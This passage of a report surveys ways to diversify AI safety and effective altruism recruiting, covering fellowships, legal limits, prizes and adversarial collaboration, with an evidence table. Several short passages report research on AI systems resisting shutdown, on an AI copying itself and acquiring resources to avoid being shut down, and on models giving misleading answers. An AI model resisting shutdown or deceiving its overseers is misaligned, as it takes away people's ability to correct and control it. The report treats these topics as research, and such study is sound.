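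ILINA has run in Africa for several years. ILINA Program (2024) offered African students and recent graduates a seminar followed by a fellowship on animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. *Junior Research Fellowship*, an advertisement for the 2026 round, describes seminars from April to June, research projects from August to November, and a $5,000 scholarship. In *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the ILINA Program asks donors to help raise the scholarship to $12,000, closer to what other fellowships pay, but the appeal was still almost $80,000 short of its goal. The program says its alumni have joined leading fellowships and organisations, but gives no numbers.

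The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes the first round of a fellowship in Cape Town, which finished in 2026. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* puts the cost at about $20,500 per fellow, eight times what Condor Camp spent per participant in South Africa. The two costs are hard to compare because a camp introduces students to a subject, while a fellowship pays them to do research.

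No regional programme has published results for a control group. Programmes with more good applicants than places could choose at random among the borderline applicants, as CeMENT's organisers did, and ask both the accepted and the rejected ones a year later what they were doing.

### Childcare and pay

A three-month fellowship in another city is difficult for anyone with small children, and one that pays little is open mainly to people with savings. The best evidence on childcare comes from studies of whole populations. When Quebec introduced childcare at five dollars a day in the late 1990s, the employment rate of mothers in two-parent families rose 7.7 percentage points more than in the rest of Canada. Most EAs are young and many have no children, so providing childcare would probably have a smaller effect on EA now than in ten years.

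Policies meant to help parents can leave mothers worse off. Many American universities delay a professor's tenure decision by a year after a child is born. Heather Antecol and colleagues studied leading economics departments that offered this to fathers as well as mothers. After the policy was introduced, men became 19 percentage points more likely to get tenure at their first university and women 22 points less likely. The researchers suggest that fathers used the year to publish more, while mothers were recovering from childbirth and looking after babies. Paying for a babysitter during a conference differs from this policy because it doesn't give anyone extra time to publish.

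### Complaints and diversity training

People who suffer harassment need someone to report it to, and a complaint procedure is meant to let them stay. Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev followed 805 American companies over 32 years and found that the number of women in management fell after companies introduced formal grievance procedures. They cite surveys in which many complainants faced retaliation and few were satisfied with the result. The number of women in management rose after companies trained managers to recognise harassment and intervene. The study was observational, and companies may have adopted procedures because they already had a problem. It suggests that a procedure that fails to protect complainants may be worse than organisers assume, but it is not a reason to have no procedure.

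Diversity training is meant to change how colleagues treat each other, but most of it seems to achieve little. Edward Chang and colleagues randomly assigned about 3,000 employees of a large company to an hour of online training on bias or on an unrelated subject. The bias training slightly improved some attitudes but had little effect on behavior in the following weeks.

Patricia Devine and colleagues had more encouraging results with a two-and-a-half-hour workshop that taught scientists at the University of Wisconsin-Madison to recognise and replace biased habits. They randomly assigned 92 departments or groups of departments to receive the workshop or not. Women's share of new hires later rose by an estimated 18 percentage points in departments that had the workshop and stayed about the same in the others. The result narrowly missed statistical significance, so an effect of that size can't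 be relied on.

### Becoming a mentor or leader

Newcomers may find it easier to imagine staying in a field if they see people like themselves further along in it. Catherine Porter and Danila Serra had two successful female graduates speak briefly to randomly chosen introductory economics classes at an American university. The talks raised the share of women who went on to major in economics by 8 percentage points, from about 9%, and had no effect on men.

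Women may be less likely than equally qualified men to put themselves forward for senior roles. Joyce He, Sonia Kang and Nicola Lacetera found that the gender gap in willingness to compete shrank when people were entered by default and could opt out, with no sign that this made anyone perform worse. MATS chose its mentors from volunteers in early 2024. It could instead consider every researcher with suitable publications unless they declined. This would also show whether the shortage of female mentors came from women not volunteering.

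Female leaders do not necessarily favour female applicants. Manuel Bagues and colleagues examined about 100,000 applications for academic promotion in Italy and Spain, where committee members were chosen at random. Having more women on a committee did not improve women's chances.

### Standards, tokenism, interest and cost

Recruiting for diversity can lower standards, as some critics fear, if it reserves places for a group. Attracting more applicants can't do this if selectors hold everyone to the same bar and judge them equally well. The effect of reserving places depends on the group's share of the applicants. Suppose that a third of the 15,000 applicants in the earlier example are women, with the same distribution of ability as the men, and that the field reserves half of its 100 places for them. The average ability of those admitted falls only from 2.80 to 2.78. If women are a tenth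 of the applicants, it falls to 2.61, below the 2.67 from the smaller pool. The lowest-ranked woman admitted is then at 1.83 and the lowest-ranked man at 2.68, a gap that colleagues might well notice.

Noticeable gaps are one source of tokenism, because people may come to doubt every woman in the field, including those who would have got in anyway. Training women separately but selecting everyone by the same process carries less of this risk, because a woman who goes from Athena to MATS has met the same standard as everyone else there.

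Others argue that women are scarce because fewer of them want to do this work. Rong Su and colleagues pooled studies of about 500,000 people and found that men were more interested in working with things and women in working with people, with a large gap of 0.93 standard deviations. If a field attracted everyone whose interest in things was at least one standard deviation above the male average, only about 14% of the people in it would be women.

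AI safety is not purely about things, however, and interest can't explain the recent rise in women's share of MATS applicants, because people's basic interests don't change that fast. Publicity, the topics on offer or some other circumstance must have kept women away before. Unequal interest is a good reason not to expect equal numbers, but it doesn't show that today's numbers reflect interest alone.

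Cost is a more practical objection. If 4% of the South African campers found positions in AI safety, the same share as in Brazil, Condor Camp would have spent about $64,000 for each person who found one. Whether this is expensive depends on how many would have found positions anyway and on what else the money could buy. Asking staff to refer women, or advertising in more places, costs almost nothing, so organisations could reasonably try those first.

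### Legal limits in the United States

Programmes that admit people by race or sex also face legal limits, which are strictest in the United States. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers with at least 15 staff to discriminate by race, sex, religion or national origin, in training as well as jobs. Section 1981 forbids racial discrimination in contracts by organisations of any size, but does not cover sex discrimination.

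In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped the Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, from running a $20,000 grant contest for businesses owned by black women, ruling that the contest probably violated Section 1981. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that people from majority groups don't need extra evidence to bring a claim under Title VII. Older Supreme Court decisions allow employers to adopt temporary plans to correct a marked imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, but relying on those decisions has become riskier.

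The federal government has also changed what it enforces. In March 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, warned that employers may break the law by restricting mentoring, networking or fellowships to one group. In February 2026 it sued a Coca-Cola bottler over a networking event that, according to the agency, excluded men. A January 2025 executive order requires organisations that receive federal grants or contracts to certify that they run no unlawful diversity programmes, and a false certification can lead to heavy penalties. This requirement affects universities, but not the many EA organisations that take no federal money.

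An AI company with a women-only fellowship would therefore be taking a serious legal risk. A small charity that mentors women but doesn't employ them may fall outside Title VII, though state law can still apply. California's Unruh Act, for example, bars many organisations from excluding people because of their sex. A programme for people living in Africa, whatever their race, carries less risk than one that selects by race. Advertising a programme where under-represented people will see it, and letting anyone apply, is safer still. In July 2025 guidance, the Justice Department warned recipients of federal money not to use neutral-sounding criteria, such as "lived experience", as deliberate proxies for race or sex.

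### Positive action in Britain and the European Union

British law is more permissive. The Equality Act 2010 lets an organisation offer training or mentoring to one group if the measure is proportionate and the organisation reasonably believes that the group is disadvantaged or has disproportionately low participation. In alignment research, women's low participation would be easy to document. In hiring, an employer may prefer a candidate from an under-represented group only over someone equally qualified, and may not do so routinely. Cheshire Police lost a case in 2019 after treating 127 candidates as equally qualified because they had all passed the same stage.

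EU law similarly lets employers prefer a woman over an equally qualified man, but only if they also consider his individual circumstances. A 2022 directive goes further for company boards, setting large listed companies a target of giving the under-represented sex 40% of non-executive seats, or a third of all seats, by 30 June 2026.

In 2019, Eindhoven University of Technology began opening its academic vacancies only to women for the first six months of recruitment. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in 2020 that this went too far, partly because it applied to every department, regardless of how many women already worked there. The university then introduced a narrower version that reserved only some posts for women.

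## Recruiting and keeping people who think differently

Athena brings women into AI safety regardless of their views on alignment. Recruiting for new ways of thinking is harder, because recruiters have to guess how applicants think from proxies such as degrees, or watch them work on a problem.

Recruiters can also filter out variety without meaning to. The term "value-aligned", which Cremer criticised, is vague enough that an interviewer can easily stretch it to cover opinions. Suppose 100 applicants all share an organisation's goal of preventing an AI catastrophe. Sixty expect a catastrophe to come from a system pursuing its own goals, and 40 expect it to come from people misusing AI. If the interviewer takes the first opinion as a sign of good values, and passes 50 of the 60 but only 10 of the 40, the second group's share falls from 40% to 17%.

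For a 2012 study, Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at elite banks, law firms and consultancies. Besides skill, the interviewees looked for applicants who shared their own hobbies, experiences and manner, which they called "fit".

### What a team has to agree on

Members of a research team can make different forecasts and prefer different methods, as long as they share a goal closely enough to recognise a good result. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote a sceptic who thought a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. That person could work on tests for dangerous capabilities alongside someone far more worried.

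Forecasts affect which projects people want. A researcher who expects AGI in two years will probably prefer quick work on existing models, and one who expects it in twenty may prefer theory. The team still has to choose a project, but anyone who disagrees with the choice has to help with it without having to change her mind.

Being part of effective altruism is a poor test of whether someone shares the goal. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for decision-makers in EA organisations. Of several statements about AI safety, they agreed most strongly that the work should include many more people who are not into EA. In 2023, Justen, Base and Li surveyed AI safety experts for the same forum. Most of those who answered a question about EA's influence thought that engaging with EA improved people's safety work, for example by helping them prioritise,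 though some thought it steered promising researchers into abstract or unproductive projects. The survey went to experts known to staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism or to their contacts, so it probably missed many who think less of EA.

An interviewer could, for instance, ask what result would convince the applicant that a project had failed. The interviewer could also ask for forecasts, as long as nobody scores the forecasts for agreement.

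### Fellowships for other disciplines

The best-known attempt to bring other disciplines into AI safety is the PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship, run by an organisation now called Principles of Intelligence. The fellowship pairs researchers, who typically have a PhD or are close to finishing one, with AI safety mentors for three months.

In *Retrospective*, Nora and Dusan describe the 2023 round, which they ran with 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Two participants worked on questions that few computer scientists would have started from. An assistant professor of law worked out how courts could use liability to make AI developers pay for risks too large to insure. A researcher who had studied predatory army ants looked for abilities that might appear in groups of language models but not in single ones.

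Through the fellowship, Nora and Dusan had more success reaching researchers in neuroscience, evolutionary theory and dynamical systems than in the social sciences. A recruiter who wants to correct a field's assumptions about people and institutions would probably need to look specifically for sociologists and political scientists.

In the next round, six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10, and most considered the mentoring more useful than their usual work, according to PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on 2024. One fellow, a biomedical researcher, studied sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to split a model's internal activity into separate features. He found that the features tend to occur together in patterns, which matters to anyone who interprets them one at a time.

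The organisers also reported that the 2024 projects dealt more with present-day AI systems and that fellows were better integrated into the AI safety community. Both changes are good signs for the fellows' careers, but they could also mean that fellows were becoming more like everyone else in the field. The organisers planned to balance research directions better in the next round. No study has measured whether fellows' methods differ from those of other newcomers, or whether any difference lasts.

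No one has compared PIBBSS fellows with similar applicants who didn't get in, so the programme's value for money is unknown. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) lists three grants totalling $1,686,290. If they paid for one cohort of 18 fellows, the size of the 2023 cohort, the cost would be about $94,000 per fellow. For summer 2026, Principles of Intelligence offered $4,000 a month plus housing support and sought applicants from fields including economics and political theory. AI Safety South Africa built on the PIBBSS model for the Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowship in Cape Town, which could bring in people from a wider range of disciplines and nationalities.

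The Center for AI Safety ran a seven-month fellowship for philosophers in 2023. One fellow, Elliott Thornley, used decision theory to study why an AI system might resist being switched off. He proved that agents whose preferences meet some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown. He then proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, and he and his colleagues tested the idea on small simulated agents. His work shows what a philosopher can contribute, but one success is weak evidence of how often such fellowships succeed.

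### Refine

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, tried to recruit for originality. In 2022 it ran Refine, a three-month programme for people who would develop their own approaches to alignment instead of joining a mentor's project. Conjecture looked for people who were "relentlessly resourceful" and curious about subjects that alignment researchers seldom discuss. It paid participants about $3,000 a month after tax and did not require them to work on Conjecture's research.

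The organiser, Adam Shimi, judged the programme harshly in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. None of the five participants had produced a radically different research agenda. Two were pursuing their own ideas, which were close to established approaches, one was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed to learn more first. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion.

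Five people are too few to show that the idea was bad. If each had a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, the chance that none would was 0.9⁵, or 59%. Three months is also a short time to start a line of research.

Shimi's explanation of what went wrong is more useful than the score. He had advertised on EA and rationalist websites and chat groups, which attracted applicants who were alike in many ways. He wrote that the programme was never going to end up with a linguist or a sociologist.

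Mentors also spent a lot of effort translating participants' ideas into a form relevant to alignment. The original announcement had warned that knowing the field could limit which ideas seemed sensible to a newcomer. Afterwards Shimi thought participants should have begun with an intensive introduction to the problem and the latest research. Newcomers can't contribute much until they understand the problem, but they learn about it from people who already think about it in a particular way. Before the introduction, a programme could ask participants to write down how they would approach the problem, then have them return to those notes at the end.

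Conjecture decided not to run Refine again. Shimi had come to doubt Refine's goal, because training people to find new approaches left the hardest part of alignment to someone else. He preferred to work on it himself, and thought MATS and PIBBSS were filling much of the gap.

### Funding unusual ideas

New ideas also need funding, and expert reviewers tend to give them lower scores. In a study published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 15 medical research proposals to 142 expert evaluators. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. The study compared scores rather than results, so the novel proposals may have been worse. But a funder that ranks proposals by average score will tend to favour familiar ones.

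Longer grants may help. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supports people for years and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute's scientists wrote many more highly cited papers, but also more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before, as you would expect if they took more risks. The comparison is observational, though, and the institute may be good at spotting scientists who are about to do their best work.

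Governments have begun to fund alignment research in other disciplines. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private funders, and invited proposals from fields such as complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. It is too early to know whether the money will produce new approaches or attract researchers who relabel their existing work.

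An organization that publishes an unsolved problem and pays for good answers doesn't have to guess how applicants think. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on the website InnoCentive. Solvers were more likely to win when the problem was further from their own field, and women did better than men. However, companies usually posted problems that their own specialists had failed to solve, and outsiders presumably entered only when they had an idea, so outsiders won't do as well on problems in general.

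The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tried this in early 2022. It asked for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows even when its training rewards a misleading answer. It received 197 proposals and awarded prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to 32 of them. Like Refine, the contest drew much of its attention from the existing community. InnoCentive's results suggest that posting such problems where mathematicians or economists look for work might bring in less familiar answers.

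### Hiring for missing expertise

Justen and colleagues received replies from 19 of the 54 experts they contacted. The respondents most wanted outreach to information security specialists, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising PhD students in machine learning. Many also wanted more senior people, including policymakers with technical expertise. Respondents to the Rethink Priorities survey at the 2024 forum rated leadership and strategy as the most valuable skill for EA to recruit, at 6.8 out of 7, while philosophical training averaged 3.0.

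A security specialist would add knowledge that most AI researchers lack, while another machine learning student would mainly add labour, which may be what an organisation needs. Both surveys are small and at least two years old, and they cover only the gaps that managers have noticed. Before 2023, a manager asked about skill shortages would have been unlikely to mention decision theorists who work on shutdown. Organisations could look for unnoticed gaps by giving people from several other fields a list of failed projects and asking what they would have tried.

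### Choosing a fifth team member

Suppose a team of four interpretability researchers can hire one more person. One candidate, Amir, does the same kind of work they do. The other, Beth, is an experimental psychologist who would design behavioural tests for language models. The team estimates that, working alone, Amir would solve 30% of the problems he tried and Beth 25%.

Suppose that interpretability methods can solve half of the team's problems. On those, Amir and each of the four researchers have a 60% chance of success, and their chances are independent. On the other half, they have no chance at all. If all four work on the same problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is

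0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴) ≈ 48.7%

Adding Amir raises this to only 49.5%, because he gets stuck on the same half of the problems. If Beth's 25% chance doesn't depend on whether interpretability works, she raises it to

0.487 + 0.25 × (1 − 0.487) ≈ 61.5%

But if she can solve only problems that interpretability can also solve, with a 50% chance on each, she raises the team's chance to 49.4%, slightly less than Amir does.

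| Situation | With Amir | With Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works on separate problems; the new person tries ten | 3 solved by Amir | 2.5 solved by Beth |
| Everyone works on the same problem; Beth can solve some that defeat the others | 49.5% chance | 61.5% chance |
| Everyone works on the same problem; Beth gets stuck where the others do | 49.5% chance | 49.4% chance |

Amir is the better choice if the team has plenty of well-understood work and too few people to do it. He would also need less supervision. If Beth's four colleagues each tried ten problems a year and spent a tenth of their time explaining interpretability to her, they would solve 1.2 fewer problems a year (4 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.3), almost half the number she would solve herself.

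Beth is the better choice if the team keeps failing at the same point and she can do something there that nobody else can. For example, its researchers might have found a feature that seems to represent deception but not know how to design a test that distinguishes deception from an honest mistake. She also needs enough authority to change the experiment. If she can only comment on a finished design, the team will benefit little from her skills.

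An ordinary selection test would favour Amir in all of these situations, because it scores each candidate alone. The team could instead give both candidates a problem it has failed to solve and see whether either makes progress. If the team needs a psychologist for only one or two questions, it could hire Amir and pay Beth for a few weeks' advice.

The choice between candidates may matter a great deal. At the 2024 forum, respondents on average valued their first choice for a junior post at $88,737 more than their second choice, and for a senior post at $455,278 more. These averages are rough, because answers varied enormously and some respondents found the questions confusing. They also depend on organisations' own rankings of candidates, which could be mistaken in just the way the example shows.

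### Writing opinions down before a discussion

Once Beth has joined, her colleagues need to hear her view before she adjusts it to match theirs. The easiest way is for everyone to write down their judgement and reasons before a discussion. Someone then circulates the notes without names, and the most senior person speaks last. This helps to prevent information cascades, though people in a team of five may recognise each other's writing.

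In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and let some of them see other people's estimates before answering again. Those students' estimates became more alike and the students became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. In a 2017 experiment by Joshua Becker and colleagues, however, exchanging estimates made groups more accurate when everyone had equal influence. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was a good one. It therefore makes sense for groups to discuss questions, but only after recording what each person thinks.

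Written notes can also reveal facts that only one person knows. Li Lu and colleagues pooled 65 studies in which groups had to combine information divided among their members. These groups talked much more about what everyone knew, and they were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. The studies mostly used short laboratory tasks, but a psychologist working with four interpretability researchers is in a similar position, knowing things the others don't.

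### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A team whose members all agree could appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. In an experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed, in groups discussing a personal injury case. Groups with a real dissenter came up with more original ideas, even when the other members knew that the devil's advocate believed the position she was arguing for. In a related experiment, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

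Nemeth suspected that role-playing removes what makes dissent effective, because a person who risks disapproval for an opinion is harder to dismiss. The experiments measured what people thought about rather than whether they decided correctly, and they used students who didn't have to work together afterwards. A devil's advocate may also be better than no dissenter. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation.

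Plenty of sceptics work in universities and AI companies, so an AI safety organisation seldom needs to ask someone to play the part. It could pay a real sceptic to review a research plan before the work starts, when the plan is still easy to change.

### Prizes for criticism

In 2022 the Centre for Effective Altruism ran a contest for criticism of the movement. It received 341 entries and split $120,000 among 31 of them. The top prizes went to a detailed review of the cost-effectiveness model used by the charity evaluator GiveWell, and to a review of an influential method for forecasting when AI will transform the economy. Both reviews required expertise, and neither questioned whether the movement should exist or who should run it.

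The contest did attract criticism of that kind, including the warning about cryptocurrency billionaires, which won no prize. Judges can reward an argument only if they recognise it as good, which is easier when the argument uses methods they already trust. Organisers could include judges from outside the movement, or set aside a prize for the entry on which the judges disagree most. They could also reassess the entries after a few years and reward those that had proved correct.

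GiveWell has changed its estimates because of criticism. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute argued that GiveWell's model of deworming treatments wrongly assumed that the treatments' effect on income would not fade. GiveWell accepted that the error mattered, estimated that correcting it would make deworming look 10% to 30% less cost-effective, and paid the critics $20,000. It then ran a contest for criticism of its work. The deworming criticism was of the easiest kind to act on, because the critics shared GiveWell's goal and disputed one number.

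Prizes can also attract methods from other disciplines. In 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded $225,000 for essays that might change its views on AI. One of the two top prizes went to three writers trained in economics, who reasoned that interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to bring explosive growth or extinction soon. Rates were low, so either investors expected neither or the market was badly wrong. This gave AI forecasters a source of evidence they had mostly ignored, though investors are not experts on AI.

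### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance what would count as evidence for each side. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most found the collaborations harder than ordinary projects but thought the results were of high quality, and conflicts were usually minor. Scholars rarely gave up their theories. One said that people don't change their minds much but "open them a little wider". Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so these findings are probably too positive.

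The Forecasting Research Institute's unusually large project on AI risk ran in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts. In an earlier tournament, all 11 had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of the worried participants.

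Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each had to summarise the other's views. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Rosenberg and colleagues report these estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

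| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Worried, start | Worried, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

Nearly all the convergence came from the worried group, and little of it came from debate. Six of its members lowered their estimates, three of them because policymakers had responded to AI better than expected. Only one mentioned learning something about the subject, which was how often other species had died out after humans arrived. The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they didn't move in any clear direction.

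The groups could summarise each other's arguments, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well, and neither do their forecasts for the next few years. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that answer was expected to narrow a typical gap only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

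The groups differed more about the decades after 2030. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at most economically valuable thinking by 2100. But the typical worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the typical sceptic by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

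Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of this disagreement to more general beliefs. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that personality may matter too, since the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and the worried participants may have been more open to new experiences.

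Social influence may also have played a part. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly take such a change as a sign of new evidence, but participants might also want to agree with their peers.

The project had no control group, and it selected people because they disagreed strongly, so less committed people might have moved further. Two opposing groups can also be wrong in the same direction. In the earlier tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

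After eight weeks the participants still held different views, but they understood the other side's well enough to explain them. For an organisation that wants to preserve disagreement, that isn't a failure. Understanding both views would help a funder choose research that is useful on either one, such as better tests for dangerous capabilities, which both groups thought could change their minds.

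### The costs of thinking differently

People from different fields work together more slowly than people from the same field. Erin Leahey and colleagues found that, among about 900 scientists, those who did more interdisciplinary research received more citations but published fewer papers. A fellow who has three months to impress an employer may therefore reasonably choose a conventional project.

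Unfamiliar ideas also take up mentors' time. A mentor who gives each fellow five hours a week for 12 weeks spends 60 hours on each. If one unusual idea in ten succeeds, each success takes 600 hours of an experienced researcher's time, some of which could have gone to fellows with more conventional plans. A mentor and fellow can limit the time lost by agreeing at the start on a quick test that the idea has to pass. The test should be based on the problem rather than on the mentor's favourite method, or ideas will fail it merely for being unfamiliar.

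Asking for dissent and then ignoring it can be worse than not asking. In a 2012 study of a Dutch healthcare organisation, Gerdien de Vries and colleagues found that employees who thought their managers did not intend to use their opinions spoke up less and had more conflict with colleagues. An organisation could require whoever makes a decision to answer the main objection in writing and name a result that would reopen the question. If it never changes a plan in a year or two of doing this, either its plans are unusually good or it is not taking the objections seriously.

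### Comparing the interventions

In the table, "strong" means a randomised trial that followed people's research careers. "Moderate" means experiments in other settings or careful observational studies, and "weak" means mainly case studies, organisers' reports or small studies without a control group. The ratings describe how good the evidence is, so a well-tested intervention can still have a small effect.

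| Intervention | Kind of diversity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mentoring women early in their careers | Demographic | Strong: helped women stay in economics |
| Asking staff specifically to refer women | Demographic | Moderate: worked in one field experiment |
| Advertisements with role models and likely pay | Demographic | Moderate: doubled applications to a coding course |
| Diversity training | Demographic | Moderate: little or uncertain effect on behaviour |
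| Women-only AI safety programmes | Demographic | Weak: participants' reports |
| Camps and fellowships in other regions | Both | Weak: no control groups |
| Open contests to solve a problem | Both | Moderate: outsiders and women did well on InnoCentive |
| Fellowships for other disciplines | Cognitive | Weak: good mentor ratings, no control groups |
| Programmes for new research agendas | Cognitive | Weak: Refine's five participants missed its target |
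| Long grants that tolerate failure | Cognitive | Moderate: more successes and more failures in biology |
| Written judgements before discussion | Cognitive | Moderate: laboratory experiments on how opinions converge |
| Appointing a devil's advocate | Cognitive | Moderate: better than no opposition, worse than real dissent |
| Prizes for criticism | Cognitive | Weak: a few cases in which critics changed estimates |
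| Adversarial collaboration | Cognitive | Weak: clarifies disagreements but seldom ends them |
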